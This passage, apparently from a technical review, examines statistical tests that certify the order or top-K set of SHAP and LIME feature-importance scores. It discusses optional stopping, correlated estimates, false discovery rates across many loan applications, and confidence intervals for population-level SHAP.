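Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, supplied the missing proof that the original KernelSHAP's scores also approach a normal distribution as the number of sampled subsets grows, and gave a formula for their variances and covariances. In an example with four features, the spread over 1,000 runs matched the formula closely with only 256 sampled subsets, but this is an easy case because four features have only 16 subsets. Mayer and Wüthrich also point out that KernelSHAP cannot be strictly unbiased,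 because a random sample of subsets sometimes fails to determine a unique solution. In their example the bias was again negligible.

These results apply to plain KernelSHAP. Under the SHAP package's default limit of ten features, a feature near the cut-off may score zero in one run and a quite different value in the next, in which case its scores are not normally distributed. Anyone who wants to certify a ranking should switch this limit off.

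Users also tend to rank scores by absolute value, so that a strong negative influence counts as much as a strong positive one. Goldwasser and Hooker allow for this by reversing the sign of negative scores and treating the results as normally distributed. This approximation makes little difference for a score several standard errors from zero. Closer to zero, the sign may be due to noise, so the approximation is weakest for the lowest ranks.

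In practice, the variances are unknown and have to be estimated. For Shapley Sampling, the spread of the individual draws gives a good estimate. For KernelSHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker used the bootstrap. They resampled the evaluated subsets 250 times, refitted the regression each time and measured how much the scores varied. In an earlier paper, *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), they found that the bootstrap and a least-squares formula gave roughly the same variances. A third method, proposed by Covert and Lee, splits the sample into groups and compares the groups' scores, but it was occasionally far off.

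Underestimating the noise can make false certificates much more common. If the standard errors are really 0.03 and the user enters 0.02, two tied features will produce a false certificate about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

The standard errors must also include every source of noise that the certificate is meant to cover. Goldwasser and Hooker filled in the unknown features with ten random draws for each subset, so the measured variance included noise from the background data. If the software uses the same 100 background rows for every subset, the standard errors don't include the noise from choosing those rows. The certificate then applies only to the exact scores for that background.

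Goldwasser and Hooker argue that LIME's coefficients also fit the framework if they come from ordinary least squares, but they tried this after-the-fact test only on SHAP. LIME's default method selects features one at a time and draws new data at each step, so it needs a correction for multiple testing.

### When scores share their noise

KernelSHAP breaks the independence assumption because its scores are estimated from the same sample and must add up to a fixed total. With two features, if income's score is 0.02 too high, debt's must be 0.02 too low. These opposite errors make the gap between the two scores noisier than the test assumes.

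The effect can change the result. In the earlier example, the three scores each had a standard error of 0.02. If their errors must sum to zero, each pair has a correlation of −0.5. The standard error of the gap between first and second then rises from 0.028 to 0.035, and the p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.083, so first place is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Fixing the total matters less when there are more features. With 20 equally noisy features, the average correlation is about −0.05, which makes a typical gap less than 3% noisier than it would be with no correlation. Some pairs may still be much more strongly correlated, either positively or negatively. A positive correlation makes the gap less noisy and the test too cautious.

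Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge this limitation. Their main defence is that KernelSHAP's error rates stayed within alpha in all their experiments. They also considered a test that allows for correlation, but found that it would need a worse assumption. Their derivation holds the other features' scores fixed. When scores are correlated, this shifts the expected values of the two features being compared by an amount that depends on unknown exact scores. The test would be valid only if these shifts never changed the order of the two features. In their simple counterexample, the scores in second and third place are positively correlated. If the third comes out high, the expected value of the second rises too, possibly above that of the first.

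Sood avoids this assumption by working with the score gaps between features inside and outside the top K, rather than holding the other scores fixed. To test one gap, the method removes the part of every other gap that is correlated with it and holds only the remainder fixed. For normal variables, that remainder is independent of the tested gap, so fixing it does not change the tested gap's distribution. The test is valid for any known covariances, as long as no two scores are perfectly correlated.

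A simple version of Sood's test is easy to apply. The variance of each gap is

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_i-x_j)=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

The user standardises the difference in score between each feature in the top K and each feature outside it, takes the smallest standardised difference, and doubles its one-sided p-value. The top-K set passes if the result is at most alpha. The 0.083 above comes from this rule. When the scores are independent, their covariance is zero and the rule gives the same answer as the test of Goldwasser and colleagues.

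The full version can certify more when some gaps are negatively correlated. In an example Sood constructed to show the difference, the full version certified the winner in nearly every trial and the simple rule in under 6%.

For KernelSHAP, estimating the covariances takes almost no extra computation, because the 250 bootstrap refits used for the variances also provide them. There seems to be little reason to keep assuming independence when testing first place or a top-K set. Sood's proof does not cover Procedure 1's ordered list, but a user can still certify an ordered top three by testing the top-one, top-two and top-three sets, each at a third of alpha, because the three sets together determine the order.

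### Error rates in practice

Goldwasser and colleagues first checked their procedures on simulated data, where the true order is known. They generated five measurements and made one up to 64 times as noisy as the others. Over 10,000 draws, the rate of false certificates was often close to the nominal 5% and almost never exceeded it.

Goldwasser and Hooker then tested the procedures on SHAP. They trained small neural networks on five datasets: census income, bank marketing, German Credit and two on breast cancer, with between 12 and 30 features. From each dataset they picked 30 test cases and explained every case 50 times with Shapley Sampling and 50 times with KernelSHAP. After each run they applied Procedure 1 to the ranking and Procedure 2 to the top-five set. For each case, the error rate was the share of the 50 runs that certified something false. The table gives the highest error rate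 for any case, over all the datasets and both procedures:

| Alpha | Shapley Sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |

All the error rates were within alpha, and they were lower than expected from a test that errs exactly 5% of the time. Such a test would make three or more errors in 50 runs, a rate of at least 6%, in nearly half of the cases. The low rates are unsurprising because the error rate reaches alpha only when features are tied or nearly tied. Runs that certified nothing also counted as error-free.

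One weakness of the experiment is that Goldwasser and Hooker treated the most common ranking over the 50 runs as the correct one instead of calculating exact scores. They argue that this ranking is almost certainly right, because a wrong one would hardly ever appear in 40 runs out of 50. But their error rates do not show that the most common ranking appeared that often, since runs without a certificate could have had any order. For the census data, they could have checked the ranking with a full calculation, because 12 features have only 4,096 subsets. The simulations don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion about the test.

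A low error rate is of limited use if the test certifies very few ranks. For more than a quarter of the cases in German Credit, the test could not certify even the top feature with alpha at 5%. The median number of certified ranks was one, and raising alpha to 20% increased it to two. The most it certified for any case was six. An older method by Neuhof and Benjamini, which corrects for all pairs of features, generally certified fewer.

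These runs used the SHAP package's default number of samples for KernelSHAP. With that many samples, a lender would have had no certified main reason to give at least one in four of these applicants. More samples would certify more of the rankings, but adding samples and repeating this test until it passes would push the error rate above alpha.

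## Sampling until the top features are certified

Goldwasser and Hooker developed two algorithms, SPRT-SHAP and StableSHAP, that alternate between sampling and testing. The user chooses K and alpha, and the algorithm stops once it certifies the top K features or reaches a limit. Both algorithms need a way to keep the repeated tests from raising the error rate.

### Why stopping at the first success inflates the error

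Suppose income and debt have equal scores, so any certificate that ranks one above the other is false. A single test with alpha at 5% issues such a certificate 5% of the time. If the test issues no certificate, and the user adds another batch of samples of the same size and tests again, noise may produce a large enough lead the second time. The probability of at least one false certificate is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty.

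Sampling without limit will eventually produce a false certificate. As samples accumulate, the estimated gap and its standard error both shrink towards zero, but their ratio keeps fluctuating and at some point crosses any fixed threshold. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

### SPRT-SHAP: checking a likelihood ratio

SPRT-SHAP is named after the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 for data that arrive over time. Wald's test compares two exact hypotheses, for instance that the gap between two scores is 0.06 and that it is zero. After each batch, the user divides the probability of the data under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. The test accepts the first hypothesis if this likelihood ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the acceptable chance of missing a real gap, and the second if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise,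 sampling continues. With α at 10% and β at 20%, the upper threshold is 8.

Nobody knows the true gap between two features in advance, so Goldwasser and Hooker use the observed gap as the first hypothesis. They also condition on which feature came first, as in the ordinary test. For the comparison with the runner-up, their ratio simplifies to

$$T=\frac{e^{z^2/2}}{2\,\Phi(z)}$$

where z is the observed gap divided by its standard error. The software computes a ratio for each lower-ranked feature and certifies a rank when all of them reach the threshold.

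SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples, so it works with KernelSHAP, which estimates every feature's score from the same set of samples. In the experiments, the software ran a test after every 1,000 samples and stopped at 50,000 if it had not succeeded.

### StableSHAP: redrawing the ambiguous pair

StableSHAP uses Shapley Sampling, which draws separately for each feature. When the test cannot separate two features, the software discards both features' samples, draws new ones and keeps the scores of all the others. It then applies the ordinary p-value again. The number of new samples per feature comes from the observed gap and the standard deviations of a single draw, s_i and s_j:

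$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\left(s_i^2+s_j^2\right)$$

The three features in the earlier example had scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10. Suppose a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.3. After 100 draws, the standard errors are 0.03 and the test for first place fails with a p-value of 0.16, as before. With alpha at 5%, the formula gives (1.96/0.06)² × 0.18, or about 193 samples per feature. If the gap were 0.006 instead of 0.06, it would take a hundred times as many, about 19,200, which exceeds the experiments' limit of 10,000 per feature.

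Even 193 samples are often too few. If the true gap is 0.06, the new estimate will fall below 0.06 about half the time, and the test will fail again. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest taking perhaps 10% more samples, but this raises the chance of success only to about 54%. An 80% chance takes roughly 390 samples, so several attempts are normal. In their experiments, they used a variant of the formula that gives more samples to the noisier feature.

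StableSHAP uses fewer samples on features whose rank is already clear. For one person in the census data, marital status ranked first by a wide margin and needed only its initial 100 samples. When Goldwasser and Hooker gave plain Shapley Sampling the same total number of samples, spread evenly over the features, its error rates were higher than StableSHAP's in every setting and often exceeded alpha.

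### Error rates and failures to certify

Goldwasser and Hooker tested both algorithms with the same five datasets and error measure as before. The table again gives the highest error rate for any input:

| Goal | Alpha | StableSHAP | SPRT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two, in order | 10% | 8% | 0% (four datasets) |
| Top two, in order | 20% | 16% | 4% (four datasets) |
| Top two, as a set | 10% | 6% | 0% |
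| Top two, as a set | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| Top five, in order | 10% | 10% | no result |
| Top five, in order | 20% | 20% | 0% (one dataset) |
| Top five, as a set | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Top five, as a set | 20% | 20% | 8% |

StableSHAP's error rate for the top five features reached alpha but never exceeded it. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but it seldom certified an ordered top five within its budget. At an alpha of 10%, it did so too rarely to give a result on any dataset.

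Much of the difference comes from the formula for T. A ratio of 8 requires a lead of 2.35 standard errors over the runner-up, while the ordinary test at the 10% level requires 1.64. SPRT-SHAP therefore needs about twice as many samples to certify the same gap, and an ordered top five requires certifying five such gaps.

### Do the stopping arguments hold?

Goldwasser and Hooker argue that SPRT-SHAP may test after any number of samples because Wald's test allows it. But Wald derived his threshold for an alternative fixed in advance. If the alternative is fixed and the features are tied, the expected value of the likelihood ratio is 1 at every stage. The probability that the ratio ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%, however often the user checks. This limit no longer holds if the best-fitting gap is chosen after seeing the data, and T does not have a finite expected value when the features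 are tied.

In SPRT-SHAP, T depends only on z, so the required lead is 2.35 standard errors at every check. This is the ordinary test with a stricter cutoff, which tied features will still pass eventually if sampling never stops. With 50 equally spaced checks, two tied features would be falsely certified about 15% of the time, against a nominal 10%. T also never falls below about 0.8, so it never reaches 0.22, the lower threshold for accepting that there is no lead. Wald's upper threshold of 8 is based on the assumption that some runs will end that way. If none can, even a test with a fixed alternative needs a threshold of 10.

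For StableSHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker argue that discarding the data makes each new test independent of the earlier ones. Independence prevents an unlucky sample from affecting the next attempt, but each attempt can still produce a false certificate. With alpha at 10%, the chance of at least one false certificate in three independent attempts on tied features is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Three attempts are realistic because, after a typical failure on tied features, the formula multiplies the sample size by seven or eight, so the attempts use 100, about 750 and about 5,700 samples before reaching the limit. The tests are also not fully independent, because StableSHAP keeps scores it has already tested.

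Exact ties are rare. If income is very slightly ahead of debt, only a certificate for debt is false, which roughly halves the rate of false certificates. Three attempts with StableSHAP then give a false certificate about 13.5% of the time, and SPRT-SHAP's rate falls from 15% to between 7% and 8%.

The experiments provide little evidence about such near-ties, because Goldwasser and Hooker counted only inputs on which the algorithm certified all K ranks in at least 90% of runs. A nearly tied pair that passes in 27% of runs would not be in the table. For the inputs that remain, the error stays low mainly because there are real gaps between the features. If the true lead is one standard error at the first attempt, the chance of certifying the wrong one of the two features falls from 5% to 0.4%, and it falls further at later attempts, which use more samples. The limits on sampling also reduce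 the error, because fewer attempts mean fewer opportunities for noise to produce a wrong certification.

It is also unclear which test StableSHAP uses. The printed pseudocode uses the threshold for T, but the text says that the algorithm uses p-values. With T, three attempts on tied features would give a false certificate only about 5.5% of the time, but the sample sizes would usually be too small, because the formula sets them for a lead of 1.64 standard errors. The measured error rates of up to 10% and 20% fit the p-value version better. Implementing the pseudocode as printed would give a stricter and slower procedure than the text describes.

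### Ways to repair the guarantee

The simplest repair is to test only once. The user first runs a pilot of 100 samples per feature to roughly estimate the gaps and the noise, and uses those estimates to choose a sample size. The user then discards the pilot data, draws a new sample for every feature and runs the test on the new data. If the test fails, the ranking stays uncertified.

Users who want more attempts can divide alpha among them, for example giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and an eighth to the third. If every attempt uses new data for every feature, the total probability of error cannot exceed alpha. With alpha at 5%, the third attempt needs a lead of 2.73 standard errors, which takes about twice as many samples as a single test.

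Goldwasser and Hooker suggest borrowing clinical trial designs that fix the number of checks in advance. With ten checks and an overall error rate of 5%, Stuart Pocock's 1977 design requires a lead of about 2.56 standard errors at every check. A design by O'Brien and Fleming requires a much larger lead at the early checks and one close to the ordinary threshold at the last. Both designs are for a single comparison, so applying them to a whole ranking would take further work.

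A test can stay valid for any number of checks by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible gaps, with weights chosen beforehand. If the two features are tied, this average has an expected value of 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With bell-shaped weights and α = 5%, the test needs a lead of at least 3.0 standard errors to separate one pair of features. In the example, that means at least 460 samples per feature instead of 193, and covering all pairs would take more samples.

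### Certifying LIME's selections

LIME needs a different procedure because it selects its features one at a time. At each step, it adds the feature most correlated with what the linear model has not yet explained. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) checks each selection before making the next by testing whether the two leading candidates would keep their order if LIME generated its altered copies again. If the result is too uncertain, the software calculates a larger sample size, generates new copies and starts again from the first feature.

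This made the selections much more repeatable. On a breast cancer dataset, ordinary LIME with 1,000 copies chose only three features consistently over 100 runs. S-LIME chose the same first four features in all 20 of its runs, and only the fifth varied. A harder case was a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 features. The average overlap between runs for ordinary LIME's first choice was 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for another, where 1 means complete agreement. S-LIME raised both to 1.

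S-LIME's selections can be repeatable without being certified. When S-LIME reaches its maximum sample size, it makes a last pass without testing and returns the features in the same format as a tested list. Zhou and colleagues also compare only the top two candidates at each step and do not correct for testing at several steps, because they saw no loss of performance.

Goldwasser and Hooker added three lines of code that flag any list whose tests have not all passed. They also ran each test at α/(2K). Dividing by K is a Bonferroni correction for the K selections, and dividing by 2 accounts for choosing the leader after seeing the data. The procedure still assumes that the runner-up is the feature hardest to rule out as the true leader, which can fail when some features are much noisier than others.

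For the top two features, the highest error rate was 6% with alpha at 10% and 8% with alpha at 20%. For the top five, the procedure made no errors on three datasets, but on the census data and one of the breast cancer datasets it certified the list too rarely to give a result, even with up to 100,000 copies.

Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that the Bonferroni correction explains the low error rates. Another likely reason is that S-LIME tests whether a repeat run would give the same result. The repeat run has noise of its own, so the test requires a lead √2 times as large. For K = 5 and an alpha of 10%, the correction and the larger lead together give a threshold of 3.29 standard errors, which takes four times as many samples as a threshold of 1.64. The Bonferroni correction does not cover S-LIME's restarts, but two tied candidates would pass a test with this threshold only about once in 1,000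 attempts.

To save time, Goldwasser and Hooker let their implementation accept leads that miss the threshold by up to 0.0001. With larger tolerances, the software sometimes reported success without keeping the error within alpha. They acknowledge that their choice of tolerance is arbitrary and say that a cautious user can set it to zero.

### Accepting answers that are nearly right

All these procedures can keep sampling to their limit on a near-tie, even when it doesn't matter which feature is ahead. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Tsepenekas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by accepting an answer within a tolerance ε. A listed feature may score no more than ε below the true K-th highest score, and an omitted feature no more than ε above it. Both conditions should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In an ordered version, features may also swap places if their scores differ by no more than ε.

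The method treats finding the top features as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines by playing them. Each feature is a machine, and each random draw of its contribution is a play. The software computes a confidence interval for every feature's score, then compares the lowest lower bound among the current top K features with the highest upper bound among the rest. It stops when the second exceeds the first by no more than ε. Until then, it samples only the two features with those bounds.

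In the three-score example with K = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the rule needs about 420 samples for each of the first two features, more than twice StableSHAP's 193. But if the two were tied, it would still stop after about 20,600 samples each, and either answer would count as correct. Goldwasser and Hooker object that the tolerance lets the wrong features into the top K. It does, but a lender may reasonably care more about avoiding an error of 0.05 than about settling a difference of 0.0001. The tolerance also limits the size of an error, while a certified order shows only that the lead is above zero.

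Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on refused credit applications, with K = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ at one in a million. The table gives the average number of times their Shapley Sampling version ran the model for one explanation. The baseline samples until every feature's interval is narrower than ε:

| Dataset | Features | Baseline | Top-four set | Top four in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 2,082,265 | 52,047 | 101,862 |
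| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 108,292 | 4,328 | 8,173 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit lines) | 23 | 748,727 | 25,471 | 55,933 |
| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 246,052 | 16,662 | 19,178 |

Each explanation compared the applicant with a single accepted applicant. Averaging over 100 background rows for every subset would multiply the numbers by 100.

SHAP@k also has an optional-stopping problem. The pseudocode in the 2023 preprint, by Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, checks its stopping rule after every new pair of draws but uses ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid for only one check. The bandit algorithm it adapts widens its intervals as the number of rounds grows. This matters little in the experiments, which set the allowed error probability, δ, to one in a million, because even a hundredfold increase would leave it at one in 10,000. It would matter much more to a user who set δ to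 5%.

### Sharing samples between features

Other bandit methods start from a fixed budget and return the best answer they can. *Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier) introduced Border Uncertainty Sampling, which concentrates on features near the border between the top K and the rest. It found the right set more often than three other methods in simulated games but has no theoretical guarantee.

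They proved a guarantee for sampling all features equally, but the required number of samples depends on the unknown gap at the border. Even if the user knew the gap was 0.06, the variance-based bound would require 6,000 samples per feature in the three-score example. That is about 30 times StableSHAP's figure, because the bound makes no assumption about the shape of the noise.

StableSHAP and SHAP@k's Shapley Sampling version draw separate random subsets for each feature, so one feature may look stronger only because it was measured against more favourable subsets. The later *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) measures every feature against the same random subset, adding the feature if it is absent and removing it if it is present. If this makes two features' errors rise and fall together, much of the noise cancels when the features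 are compared. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 193 samples in the example to 97. Sharing a subset also reduces the number of model runs needed to measure all d features once from 2d to d + 1.

The fixed-budget versions of this method give no certificate, so Kolpaczki and colleagues combined shared subsets with SHAP@k's stopping rule and its focus on two features at a time. The result, CMCS@K, needed between 9% and 25% fewer model evaluations than SHAP@k on ten tasks, with K = 5, ε = 0.0005 and δ = 1%. Most of the saving probably comes from reusing evaluations, since measuring two features on a shared subset takes three evaluations instead of four. The stopping rule looks at each feature's interval separately, so it doesn't benefit from the cancelled noise. Focusing on the right features mattered more than reuse. On the global census task, sharing subsets without that focus took 137,861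 evaluations, compared with 30,995 for CMCS@K.

On six of the ten tasks, however, evaluating every subset would have taken less computation than either method. One of these tasks was to explain an image classifier's output with 14 features, which have 16,384 subsets. CMCS@K used 108,267 evaluations on average, and SHAP@k used 135,851. The same is true of Give Me Some Credit in the table above, where 11 features have 2,048 subsets and SHAP@k ran the model 4,328 times. With so few features and a fixed way of filling in the unknown ones, a user can compute the exact scores and needs no certificate against estimation noise.

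## What the error rate covers: one case, many cases, a whole population

A certificate is useful when exact scores are impractical to compute, but it covers less than many readers would assume. Suppose a test certifies income as the top feature in Alice's application at the 5% level. The 5% refers to repeated runs of the explanation software on that one application. If the lender ran it 1,000 times, at most 50 runs on average would certify a false result. The application, the model, the value function and the background stay the same across these runs. Changing any of them may change the exact scores, and the certificate does not apply to the new scores.

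### One application, one model

Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments also fixed one network and one value function per dataset, and calculated a separate error rate for each input. The results therefore support the guarantee for one case at a time, but do not show what share of all the certificates issued was wrong.

The guarantee holds equally well for a poor model. For example, the German Credit network classified 72% of applicants correctly, but labeling every applicant a good risk would be correct for 70% of the dataset.

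A certified lead can be negligible. The certificate also doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, because Goldwasser and Hooker ranked absolute scores. The top feature on a refused application could be one that counted in the applicant's favour. They also mention ranking signed scores, with all the signs reversed when the scores add up to a negative number. This suits refusals better because the features that lowered the prediction most then come first.

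Within one application, the error rate covers every certified rank, provided the test stops at the first failure. Goldwasser and Hooker also suggest testing every rank separately and marking the significant ones, as statistical software does for regression coefficients. They warn that the chance of at least one false result among those marked may then exceed alpha. If an application has three separate pairs of tied features, each with an independent 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is about 14%.

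### A thousand applications

A lender that explains 1,000 applications at the 5% level can expect up to 50 false certificates. If only 200 applications get a certificate, up to a quarter of those certificates could be wrong.

The error rate is the probability that a run issues a false certificate, so a run that certifies nothing counts as error-free. Someone who has just received a certificate wants to know what share of issued certificates are false, which can be far higher. If Alice's top two features are exactly tied, every certificate for first place is false, even though the error rate is only 5%.

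A quarter is slightly too pessimistic in this example. An application has the full 5% chance of a false certificate only if its leading features are tied. Tied applications rarely get certificates, so most of the 200 certificates must come from applications with a clear leading feature. In the worst case, about 842 applications have exact ties and produce 42 false certificates, while the other 158 have a clear leading feature and produce correct ones, so 21% of the certificates are false. If the ties are only near-ties, about half of the 42 certificates will be correct by chance, which halves that share.

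This problem shrinks as the test succeeds more often. On German Credit, the test certified first place for fewer than three-quarters of the inputs. Dividing 5% by 75% gives a ceiling of about 7% on the share of certificates that are false, or slightly more if fewer inputs passed.

The right correction depends on which error rate the lender wants to limit. The table assumes that each application involves one claim, such as which feature comes first, and that the feature scores are independent and equally noisy. The lead is the gap between the top two features' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap.

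| What the lender limits | p-value needed | Lead needed | Samples, relative to an uncorrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate for each application, to 5% | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1 |
| The expected share of false certificates, to 5% | 0.01, if 200 applications pass | 2.58 | 1.7 |
| The expected number of false certificates, to one | 0.001 | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| The chance of any false certificate, to 5% | 0.00005 | 4.06 | 4.3 |

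The last row is a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 applications. The second row uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, which limits the false discovery rate. The lender sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 0.00005, the second with 0.0001, and each later one with a limit 0.00005 higher than the one before, so the 200th limit is 0.01. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and certifies that application and all those before it.

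The procedure works as stated if the errors in different applications are independent. They may not be if a script resets the random seed before each application, because every applicant then gets the same sampled subsets. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows for any dependence, but with 1,000 applications it makes every limit about 7.5 times stricter. Drawing new subsets for each applicant avoids this source of dependence without making the limits stricter.

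For a lender that sends out only certified reasons, the natural error rate to limit is the share of certificates that are false. Avoiding even one false certificate in 1,000 takes far more computing time and would leave more applicants without a certified reason.

### What to report when the test fails

If a test fails to establish the order of two features, the report should show the order as unresolved rather than call the features equal. In the earlier example with scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10 and standard errors of 0.03, the test for first place failed with a p-value of 0.16. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two features runs from −0.02 to 0.14, so the second feature could be slightly ahead or the first could be well ahead. Calling them practically equal would require an interval containing only differences too small to matter.

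The user can often still report a weaker result, either a shorter ranking or, as in this example, the top two features as an unordered set ranked above the third.

Testing the set only after the order has failed raises the chance of a false positive, because a result due to noise can now pass either test. The simplest remedy is to plan both tests in advance and run each at half of alpha. The set in the example had a p-value of 0.001, so it still passes easily at 2.5%.

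*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) recommends the same kind of tiered report for a different source of uncertainty, the output values stored in a tree model's leaves. When features 1 and 2 cannot be ordered but both stay above feature 3, the report is {1, 2} ≻ {3}. The paper also warns against comparing the features' separate score intervals, because their extremes may come from leaf values that could never occur together. The comparison should use the same leaf values for both features.

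If the set fails too, the honest report gives the scores with their standard errors and no ranking.

### Ranks for a whole population

A global score is usually calculated from a sample of cases. A different sample of applicants can therefore give a different global ranking, even if the software calculates every local score exactly.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, use a gradient-boosted model of bicycle hire to show that a feature ranking can depend on which observations are sampled. For each of 1,000 samples of 50 observations, they calculated exact SHAP scores and averaged their absolute values. One order, which ranked working-day status above the month, appeared in 69.4% of samples. Another, with those two features swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

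They define a feature's true rank as the one it would have with an infinite sample of cases, for a fixed model and explanation method. Their procedure gives each feature an interval of possible ranks. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals simultaneously contain their features' true ranks.

The procedure compares every pair of features in both directions. Each comparison is a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the two features' absolute scores in every case and tests whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing matters because the scores come from the same cases. Suppose income averages 0.12 and debt 0.10 over 100 applicants, and both have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores are uncorrelated, income's lead of 0.02 is 1.8 standard errors. If their correlation is 0.5, the differences vary less and the same lead is 2.5 standard errors.

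Seven features require 42 tests, so the p-values need a correction. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with α/42, the next with α/41 and so on, stopping at the first failure. They also offer a bootstrap method that accounts for correlations between the tests.

Each successful test places one feature above another, and counting these results gives the intervals. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that the tests placed above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number placed below it. Suppose that with four features the tests place income above savings, income above age, and debt above savings, but settle nothing else:

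| Feature | Placed above it | Placed below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | savings, age | 1 to 2 |
| Debt | none | savings | 1 to 3 |
| Savings | income, debt | none | 3 to 4 |
| Age | income | none | 2 to 4 |

To find the top two features, a user reports every feature whose interval includes rank 1 or 2, here income, debt and age. With probability at least 1 − α, this list contains the true top two. The list may be longer than two, but the procedure always gives an answer, whereas a test of a top-two set either certifies exactly two features or certifies nothing. The guarantee still holds if the user chooses K, the number of top features, after seeing the intervals, because it covers all the intervals at once.

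Neuhof and Benjamini's method needs no special treatment for true ties, because each tied feature has a range of true ranks and its interval should contain the whole range. In one of their examples, the model gave 31 of 118 features a score of zero, and each of the 31 got an interval covering the last 31 places. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025), which also targets global rankings, assumes no ties among the top k.

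In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini aimed for 90% coverage, but actual coverage was almost 100% in nearly all settings. They acknowledge that their intervals are therefore wider than necessary. Their baseline, a simple bootstrap of the ranks, had coverage below 90% in some settings. Coverage can also fall below the target with their own method when a few cases have extremely large scores, because the t-test then needs many more cases.

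The guarantee assumes exact local scores, which can be computed for tree models. If the software estimates the local scores by sampling, averaging their absolute values adds a bias that more cases do not remove. For example, if a feature's exact score is zero in every case and its estimates have a standard error of 0.02, their absolute values average about 0.016. An irrelevant feature with noisy estimates can therefore outrank a feature with a small real effect and precise estimates. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty from the choice of background rows when all cases share the same ones.

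Goldwasser and Hooker say their test also works for global averages, although their SHAP experiments explained single inputs. When the global scores all come from the same cases, the paired test is safer because it does not assume independent features.

### From the model to the data

All the guarantees so far describe a trained model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes tests of global importance for genetic data with the same restriction. The tests treat the local Shapley values of independent test patients as repeated draws, and the paper notes that inference from these values leaves out the uncertainty in the trained model.

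Many researchers nonetheless use the scores to draw conclusions about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42% used the explanations as evidence about the data, for example to claim that one factor matters more to an outcome than another. A statistical guarantee for the model's ranking does not support such a claim, because the model may have learned the relationship imperfectly.

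*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides confidence intervals for claims about the data. It replaces the model's prediction in the SHAP formula with E[Y | X], the true average outcome for cases with the same features. The intervals are for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP scores of E[Y | X] over the whole population.

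The true relationship between the features and the outcome is unknown, so the obvious method is to train an accurate model, calculate its SHAP scores and average their squares. Any error in the model carries over to this "plug-in" estimate. Suppose income is the only feature, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome rises by 0.5 for each unit of income. The true SHAP score is 0.5 times income, so the mean squared score is 0.25. A model that has learned a slope of 0.4, perhaps because its training method shrinks coefficients, gives 0.16. Averaging over more cases would estimate 0.16 more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.25.

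More training data reduces the model's error, but usually more slowly than it narrows a plug-in confidence interval. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, while a flexible model's error might shrink only with the fourth root. At 10,000 cases, the first rate gives 1/100 and the second 1/10, so the bias from the model's error can be much larger than the interval.

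Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections to the plug-in estimate. For the mean squared score, each pair of cases contributes

$$\hat\phi(X)^2+\hat\gamma(X)\,\bigl[\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\bigr]+\hat\alpha(X')\,\bigl[Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr]$$

Here μ̂ is the trained model, and φ̂ is a separate function fitted to give a feature's SHAP score for any case. X is the features of one case, and X′ and Y′ are the features and actual outcome of another. ψ is the SHAP score calculated from the model with X′ as the only background row. The final estimate averages over all pairs of cases, using each case both as X and as (X′, Y′).

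The first correction compares the fitted SHAP function with scores calculated from the model, so it removes errors from fitting that function. The second compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The weights γ̂ and α̂ convert these errors into their effects on the final average. For the mean squared score, γ̂ is twice the fitted SHAP score.

In the income example, the fitted SHAP function agrees with the model, so the first correction averages zero. The model's slope is too low by 0.1, so on average the outcome exceeds the prediction by 0.1 times income. The weight is 0.8 times income, so the second correction averages 0.08. It raises the estimate from 0.16 to 0.24, and the remaining error of 0.01 is the square of the model's error in the slope. In general, the corrections leave only squares and products of errors. An error that shrinks a little faster than one over the fourth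 root of n is then small enough for a valid interval.

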